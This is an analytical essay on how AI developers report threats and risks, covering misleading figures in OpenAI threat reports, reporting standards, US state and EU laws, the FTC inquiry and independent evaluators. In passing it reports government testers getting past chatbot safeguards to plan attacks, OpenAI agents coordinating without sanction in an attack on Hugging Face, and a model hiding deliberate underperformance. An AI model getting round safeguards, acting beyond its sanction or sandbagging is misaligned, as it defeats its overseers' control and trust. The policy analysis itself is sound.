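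OpenAI's ratings help readers most when a case sounds more serious than it was. In August 2026, OpenAI described an elaborate fake think tank, the International Burke Institute, which claimed to have Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of Category 3 and stated that its immediate impact seemed limited. The investigators also reported how many articles they checked on the institute's website, which is rare in a threat report. Of the 36 they checked, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. If they chose the 36 at random, the share of copies across the whole site is probably between 82% and 98%, but they didn't explain how they chose them.

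OpenAI sometimes applies Nimmo's scale loosely. It added the labels "low end" and "top end", for which Nimmo gives no rule. Its June 2026 rating is also confusing, because it put "this activity" in Category 1 for staying on one platform after writing that one of the two campaigns posted on several. By Nimmo's definition, a campaign on several platforms that reaches no new communities belongs in Category 2. The rating may apply only to the other campaign. OpenAI could avoid such doubts by rating each campaign separately and citing the post or article that justifies the category.

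The scale also doesn't suit operations that aim at a few people. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that the scale works for operations that need to go viral but not for those that build relationships or join a community. In one of OpenAI's February cases, users who were probably in China drafted emails offering US officials and policy analysts paid consulting work, much as a foreign intelligence service might. Such a scheme could succeed with one reply from the right official, though almost nobody else would see the email.

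### One claim rewritten

OpenAI's February report also describes "Date Bait", a scam that lured Indonesian men to a fake dating service and then demanded ever larger payments. According to the opening paragraph, the operators were "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month". Two pages later, OpenAI says its main evidence is what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. Those inputs suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of *targets* at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either claim.

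A target is not yet a victim. If the scammers were talking to 300 men and 5% of them paid, there would be 15 victims. The scammers may also have exaggerated to please their supervisors. The opening claim could still be right, but a journalist who quoted it would give readers no idea how uncertain it was. A fuller version might read:

> OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts and one business customer for running a romance scam aimed at Indonesian men. The operators very likely worked from Cambodia. Their own records suggest they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took thousands of dollars a day. We have low confidence in these figures because we could not check them against payments or complaints, and we do not know what share of the targets paid. The scammers used AI for advertisements, an automated receptionist, translation and management reports. People ran similar scams before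 AI, and we have not estimated what this one would have earned without it. We chose this case for publication, so it does not show how common such scams are among our users.

Only OpenAI's investigators can decide whether "low" is the right grade, but it seems reasonable for a figure that comes from criminals describing their own success. OpenAI could improve the passage further by adding the number of accounts, the dates covered and the number of scam networks it banned in the same period. To estimate what AI contributed, investigators would need something like the scam centre's takings before and after it introduced the automated receptionist. OpenAI thinks targeted advertisements were a key driver of the scam, so much of the scam's income may have had little to do with AI.

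This version is too long for a headline, but a shorter one such as "Scammers used ChatGPT in dating fraud that may have targeted hundreds" can keep the main caveat. The only caveat an editor could keep from the original sentence is "likely".

Investigators should also publish original figures where they can, because readers may catch mistakes. OpenAI reproduces a letter demanding 20.5 million rupiah from one victim and converts this to $12,000. At roughly 17,000 rupiah to the dollar, the correct figure is about $1,200. The error makes each theft look ten times as large, and readers can spot it only because OpenAI included the amount in rupiah.

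Another claim in the same report deserves more confidence. It describes criminals who posed as lawyers and offered to recover money that people had already lost to fraud. OpenAI again relied heavily on the scammers' inputs for evidence of the losses, but the FBI and at least one impersonated law firm had published warnings about the scheme. A rewritten claim should mention these warnings because they show that people outside OpenAI had evidence of the fraud.

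### Gaps in the standards

Much of the most disputed evidence of 2026 comes from tests that STREAM doesn't cover. The first version excludes hacking tests, trials with human participants and *red-teaming*, in which experts probe a model for weaknesses. McCaslin and colleagues think that extending it to other dangers would be fairly easy. For tests like Zero Energy, a new version would need to have testers report the budget for each run, whether human defenders were present and any faults in the simulated network. Testers should also report how they scored cheating, which made a large difference to METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

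None of these standards requires developers to explain how they selected their threat cases. A single sentence would help, such as "we investigated 240 groups of accounts and chose these eight because their methods were new". There is also no agreed way to measure how much AI contributed to a real operation, since ATT&CK covers only an operation's techniques and the Breakout Scale covers only its reach. The 2026 conference paper proposes a framework to help assess this for influence operations, but it doesn't cover hacking or fraud.

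Developers also don't always explain their corrections. Anthropic, for example, softened its attribution of GTG-1002 and raised its figure for Alibaba without fully explaining either change. A public list of changes, with dates and reasons, would let people who cited an earlier version update their work.

STREAM applies to model reports but not to the blog posts, press releases or interviews that introduce them, which far more people will read. Even within a report, a developer can meet every criterion and still put an alarming claim at the top and its main caveat thirty pages later. A standard could prevent this, and the confusion over Anthropic's biology cases, by requiring the caveat to appear wherever the claim does.

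## Legal duties and outside checks

California's SB 53 forbids developers of the most powerful AI models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk. The rule isn't limited to particular documents, so it seems to cover blog posts and interviews as well as system cards. New York's RAISE Act uses the same words in its *Transparency requirements* (New York State Senate, 2026), which take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026.

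### Three state laws

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They can include these summaries in a system card.

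The act doesn't require the number of runs, a margin of error or a human comparison, so a report could comply and still omit much of what STREAM recommends. The act is stricter than STREAM about redactions. A developer that removes material must describe the kind of material and the reason for removing it, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
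|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |

Incident reports go to state officials and are exempt from public-records laws. The public will get only anonymised totals once a year. The definition of an incident is also narrow, because loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. No injuries have been reported from the attack on Hugging Face, so it would probably count only if OpenAI's agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the attack meets that test.

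Only large developers face these penalties, and only the state attorney general can sue for them. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, a $1 million penalty equals less than 11 minutes of revenue. A smaller frontier developer that misled the public would break California's rule but would face no penalty under the act. California and New York both reduced their penalties. California's maximum was once $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York's maximums were once $10 million and $30 million.

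### Europe's model report

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. If a model poses what the act calls systemic risk, its developer must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give the EU's AI Office a Model Report when they put such a model on the market.

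The report must justify releasing the model and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This could fill one of the gaps researchers found when they scored model reports with STREAM. But the AI Office will benefit more than the public, because the code requires developers to publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can impose a fine if a developer answers a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, so a developer that misleads officials by leaving out a bad result can be fined. However, the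 AI Act has no rule like California's on public statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer could exaggerate in a press release without breaking the Act.

### Exaggeration and silence

The American state rules apply to claims that overstate a risk as well as those that understate it. But they exempt a developer's good-faith statements if they were reasonable in the circumstances. For example, someone could argue that OpenAI was misleading when it wrote that GPT-6 Astra "reaches" the High level in biology. But a lawsuit would probably fail because OpenAI called the label precautionary in the same chapter.

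According to the National Law Review, the earlier version of New York's act forbade developers to "knowingly" make false or materially misleading "statements or omissions" in documents produced under the act. The current version drops the word "knowingly", the mention of omissions and the restriction to those documents. A developer may therefore now be liable for a careless false statement in an interview, but probably not for saying nothing.

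The required summaries limit this silence, because a large developer that leaves out a required result has not published a compliant document. But a developer whose framework doesn't call for testing a model with the safeguards off may never run that test, and so may never have an alarming result to disclose.

Officials will probably find concealment easier to prosecute than exaggeration. A disaster leaves victims, and internal messages may show that the company knew of the danger. The victims of exaggeration are less obvious. They may be researchers who lost access to a useful tool, or customers who paid too much for an ordinary one.

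### Do the rules reach threat reports?

None of these laws requires a developer to publish a threat report, but the state rules on false statements could apply to a report that makes a claim about *catastrophic risk*. All three states define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

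Most of the disputed claims in threat reports don't fit this definition:

| Claim | Would the state rules apply? |
|---|---|
| Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work in GTG-1002 (Anthropic) | Probably not, because this describes a spying campaign in which people approved the main steps |
| Scammers were "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month" (OpenAI) | No, because people ran the scam and the reported sums were far too small |
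| Scientists used Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development" (Anthropic) | Possibly, but the qualifications would make it hard to prove the claim misleading |
| Astra may have Critical cyber capability, which OpenAI "cannot rule out" | Probably, but the claim is so vague that it would be hard to prove false |
| Researchers used AI models "to develop biological weapons" (Washington Examiner) | No, because the rules bind only developers |

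These laws also don't help someone wrongly blamed in a threat report. New York and Illinois explicitly give private parties no right to sue under their acts. A company such as Moonshot could try suing for defamation, but the scientists in Anthropic's biology cases would struggle to do so because Anthropic didn't name them.

Government assessments are also outside these laws. Tests by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, show another way to prevent exaggeration. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* describes the GAO's covert tests of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in spring 2026. Investigators got around each platform's safeguards in less than 12 hours of testing. They used the platforms' answers, outside sources and their own experience to plan attacks, and judged the plans largely viable.

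All four companies submitted written responses. GAO agreed with Anthropic that GAO had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results did not support comparisons between the platforms. Including companies' responses is good procedure because readers get the main objections along with the findings. Developers could do the same in threat reports by inviting companies they accuse to respond before publication.

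Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit, said it was a question of "when – not if" someone would use AI to carry out a major attack unless Congress acted. GAO's tests can't support that forecast. The investigators contributed their own expertise, so the tests don't show what an amateur could do or how much the models added.

### The FTC inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces older consumer protection law, which covers a wider range of claims. The agency can treat a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, even if no one dies and the harm is below $1 billion.

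On 30 September 2026, an official confirmed that the FTC was investigating AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive acts, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Two weeks later, the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An investigation isn't an accusation, as Infobae notes, and the agency had announced no formal action against either company by 4 November.

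The marketing documents are the most useful for checking public claims, because FTC staff could compare what a company told its customers about safety with its internal records of what went wrong. Outsiders can't make that comparison. The inquiry seems to be mainly about safety failures, though, so a company that made its model sound too dangerous is a less likely target. Threat reports about foreign spies are also not closely related to consumer protection, unless a company uses them to sell something.

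The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Reuters in September that reviews of the logs showed AI systems following instructions and not acting on their own, according to Infobae. This is misleading if he meant to include the Hugging Face attack. The agents were working on a task OpenAI had given them, but METR described their coordination as unsanctioned.

The inquiry also includes METR, an evaluator that had examined incidents at the two companies under investigation. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) lists all three together, so someone who sees only the title could think METR had released a dangerous product. The FTC may simply want METR's records, but even that could make outside checks harder, because companies may give evaluators less access if they expect their notes to reach a regulator.

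States can also use consumer law. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under it in October, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Their suit concerns harm to children who use ChatGPT, not the accuracy of OpenAI's reports on its models or on threats.

### The White House accord

The day before the FTC confirmed its inquiry, leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. ABC News reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson called the commitments voluntary and President Trump said they were "morally" binding. The accord has no penalty for breaking them, but if a company falsely advertises that it keeps them, the FTC could argue that the advertising is deceptive.

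A task force that Trump created and Ferguson co-chairs followed up by ordering all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, according to Infobae. But by the start of December the accord had led to "no new laws, no real enforcement", according to an Axios article that Ya Libnan reposted as *AI leaders beg* (2026).

In July, a Republican and a Democrat introduced a House bill that would require independent audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, which will give them subpoena power, as Hendrix and Jackson (2026) point out in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. Subpoenas could bring out records the companies have not published, though members of Congress have political reasons to pick the most alarming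 ones.

### Who pays, who publishes and what they can see

An outside check is only as independent as its terms. AEF-1, a standard from a group called the AI Evaluator Forum, covers the most important ones. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, helped write the standard and has published an account of how it applies it. Its terms differ from those of the Illinois audit and the GAO test:

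| | SecureBio | Illinois auditor, from 2028 | GAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The developer covers the costs of some assessments, and SecureBio takes no funding for others | The developer | The US government |
| Who controls publication | SecureBio, after the developer has marked confidential business information | The developer, which must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days | GAO, with written responses from the companies |
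| Access | A version close to the one on release, and on request one without safeguards | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | The platforms themselves, without special access |

SecureBio never accepts funding that depends on its results, and it discloses who paid. Developers may not redact its findings to hide a poor result. If SecureBio redacts something, it states whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions. It has published its own reports, including one on GPT-5.5, so that developers can't present its findings out of context. It also keeps some questions secret to check whether models have seen the answers to the others.

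These are good terms, but developers can still refuse access. SecureBio can only request a version without safeguards, though it promises to state publicly if its access was inadequate. It promises an independent report only when it thinks disclosure is appropriate, and it assesses its own compliance with AEF-1.

The Illinois audit instead checks whether the developer complied with the law, although Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it a safety audit of frontier models. DLA Piper (2026) describes it more precisely as an audit of compliance with the section on frontier AI frameworks. If a developer's framework requires only a 20-question test of biological knowledge, the developer could run that test, report it accurately and pass the audit without learning much about how dangerous its model is.

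The audit could still improve the wording of reports. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is earlier than the one the governor signed, puts the rule on false statements in the same section that the auditor must check. If the signed act has the same structure, auditors could compare a company's public claims about catastrophic risk with the unredacted evidence. The engrossed bill would let the developer require auditors to review that evidence on its premises and restrict their note-taking. These limits protect secrets but make it harder for an auditor to defend an unwelcome finding later.

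*Embedded evaluators* are outsiders who work inside a company for an extended period. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. They could see tests that a company ran but decided not to publish, which readers of the finished report would miss. If they also had access to misuse investigations, they could check how the company chose its threat cases.

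But evaluators embedded in a company are not necessarily independent of it. They may depend on the company for computer access and possibly their pay, and working beside its staff every day could make them reluctant to embarrass it. The company may also be able to redact their findings, as OpenAI could with METR's. Embedded evaluators should at least have the right to say publicly that they disagree with a conclusion, even if they must keep the details secret.

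On 30 November Amodei called for laws requiring embedded evaluators and independent audits, Ya Libnan reports. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, objected that big companies can afford such fixed costs but start-ups can't. Fixed costs do weigh more on smaller companies. A $5 million audit takes 1% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million, but only 0.01% of one earning $50 billion. The Illinois audit requirement applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million, so it wouldn't cover most start-ups or any dangerous models they released.

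### Will liability make companies say less?

A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* thinks the law's rule against misleading statements discourages companies from talking about catastrophic risk, because a company that says nothing can't make a false statement.

The penalty alone is unlikely to have this effect. A warning with a 2% chance of leading to a $1 million penalty has an expected cost of $20,000, which is trivial for a large developer. Investors may matter more. A 2% chance of a dispute that cut the value of a $500 billion company by 0.1% would have an expected cost of $10 million. Anthropic told prospective investors that the FTC inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, according to Infobae.

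The laws protect honest mistakes and require some disclosure, which is the best reply to this concern. California's legislators added the good-faith exemption before the act passed, and a large developer can't legally omit its risk summaries to avoid liability. Since the act took effect, companies have continued to publish alarming material, including Anthropic's 154-page threat report and OpenAI's finding that Astra could hide deliberate underperformance. This suggests that the rule hasn't stopped companies from disclosing such material, though outsiders don't know what the companies' lawyers removed.

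The reply is weaker for threat reports, which companies can legally stop publishing. Lawyers may also make the remaining reports vaguer, because "could" and "cannot rule out" are much harder to prove false than a number. New York has a way to limit vagueness in model reports. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) allows the state's new AI office to consider additional publication requirements. The office could use that power to require companies to publish the number of runs, the safeguards in place and the margin of error for each important test.
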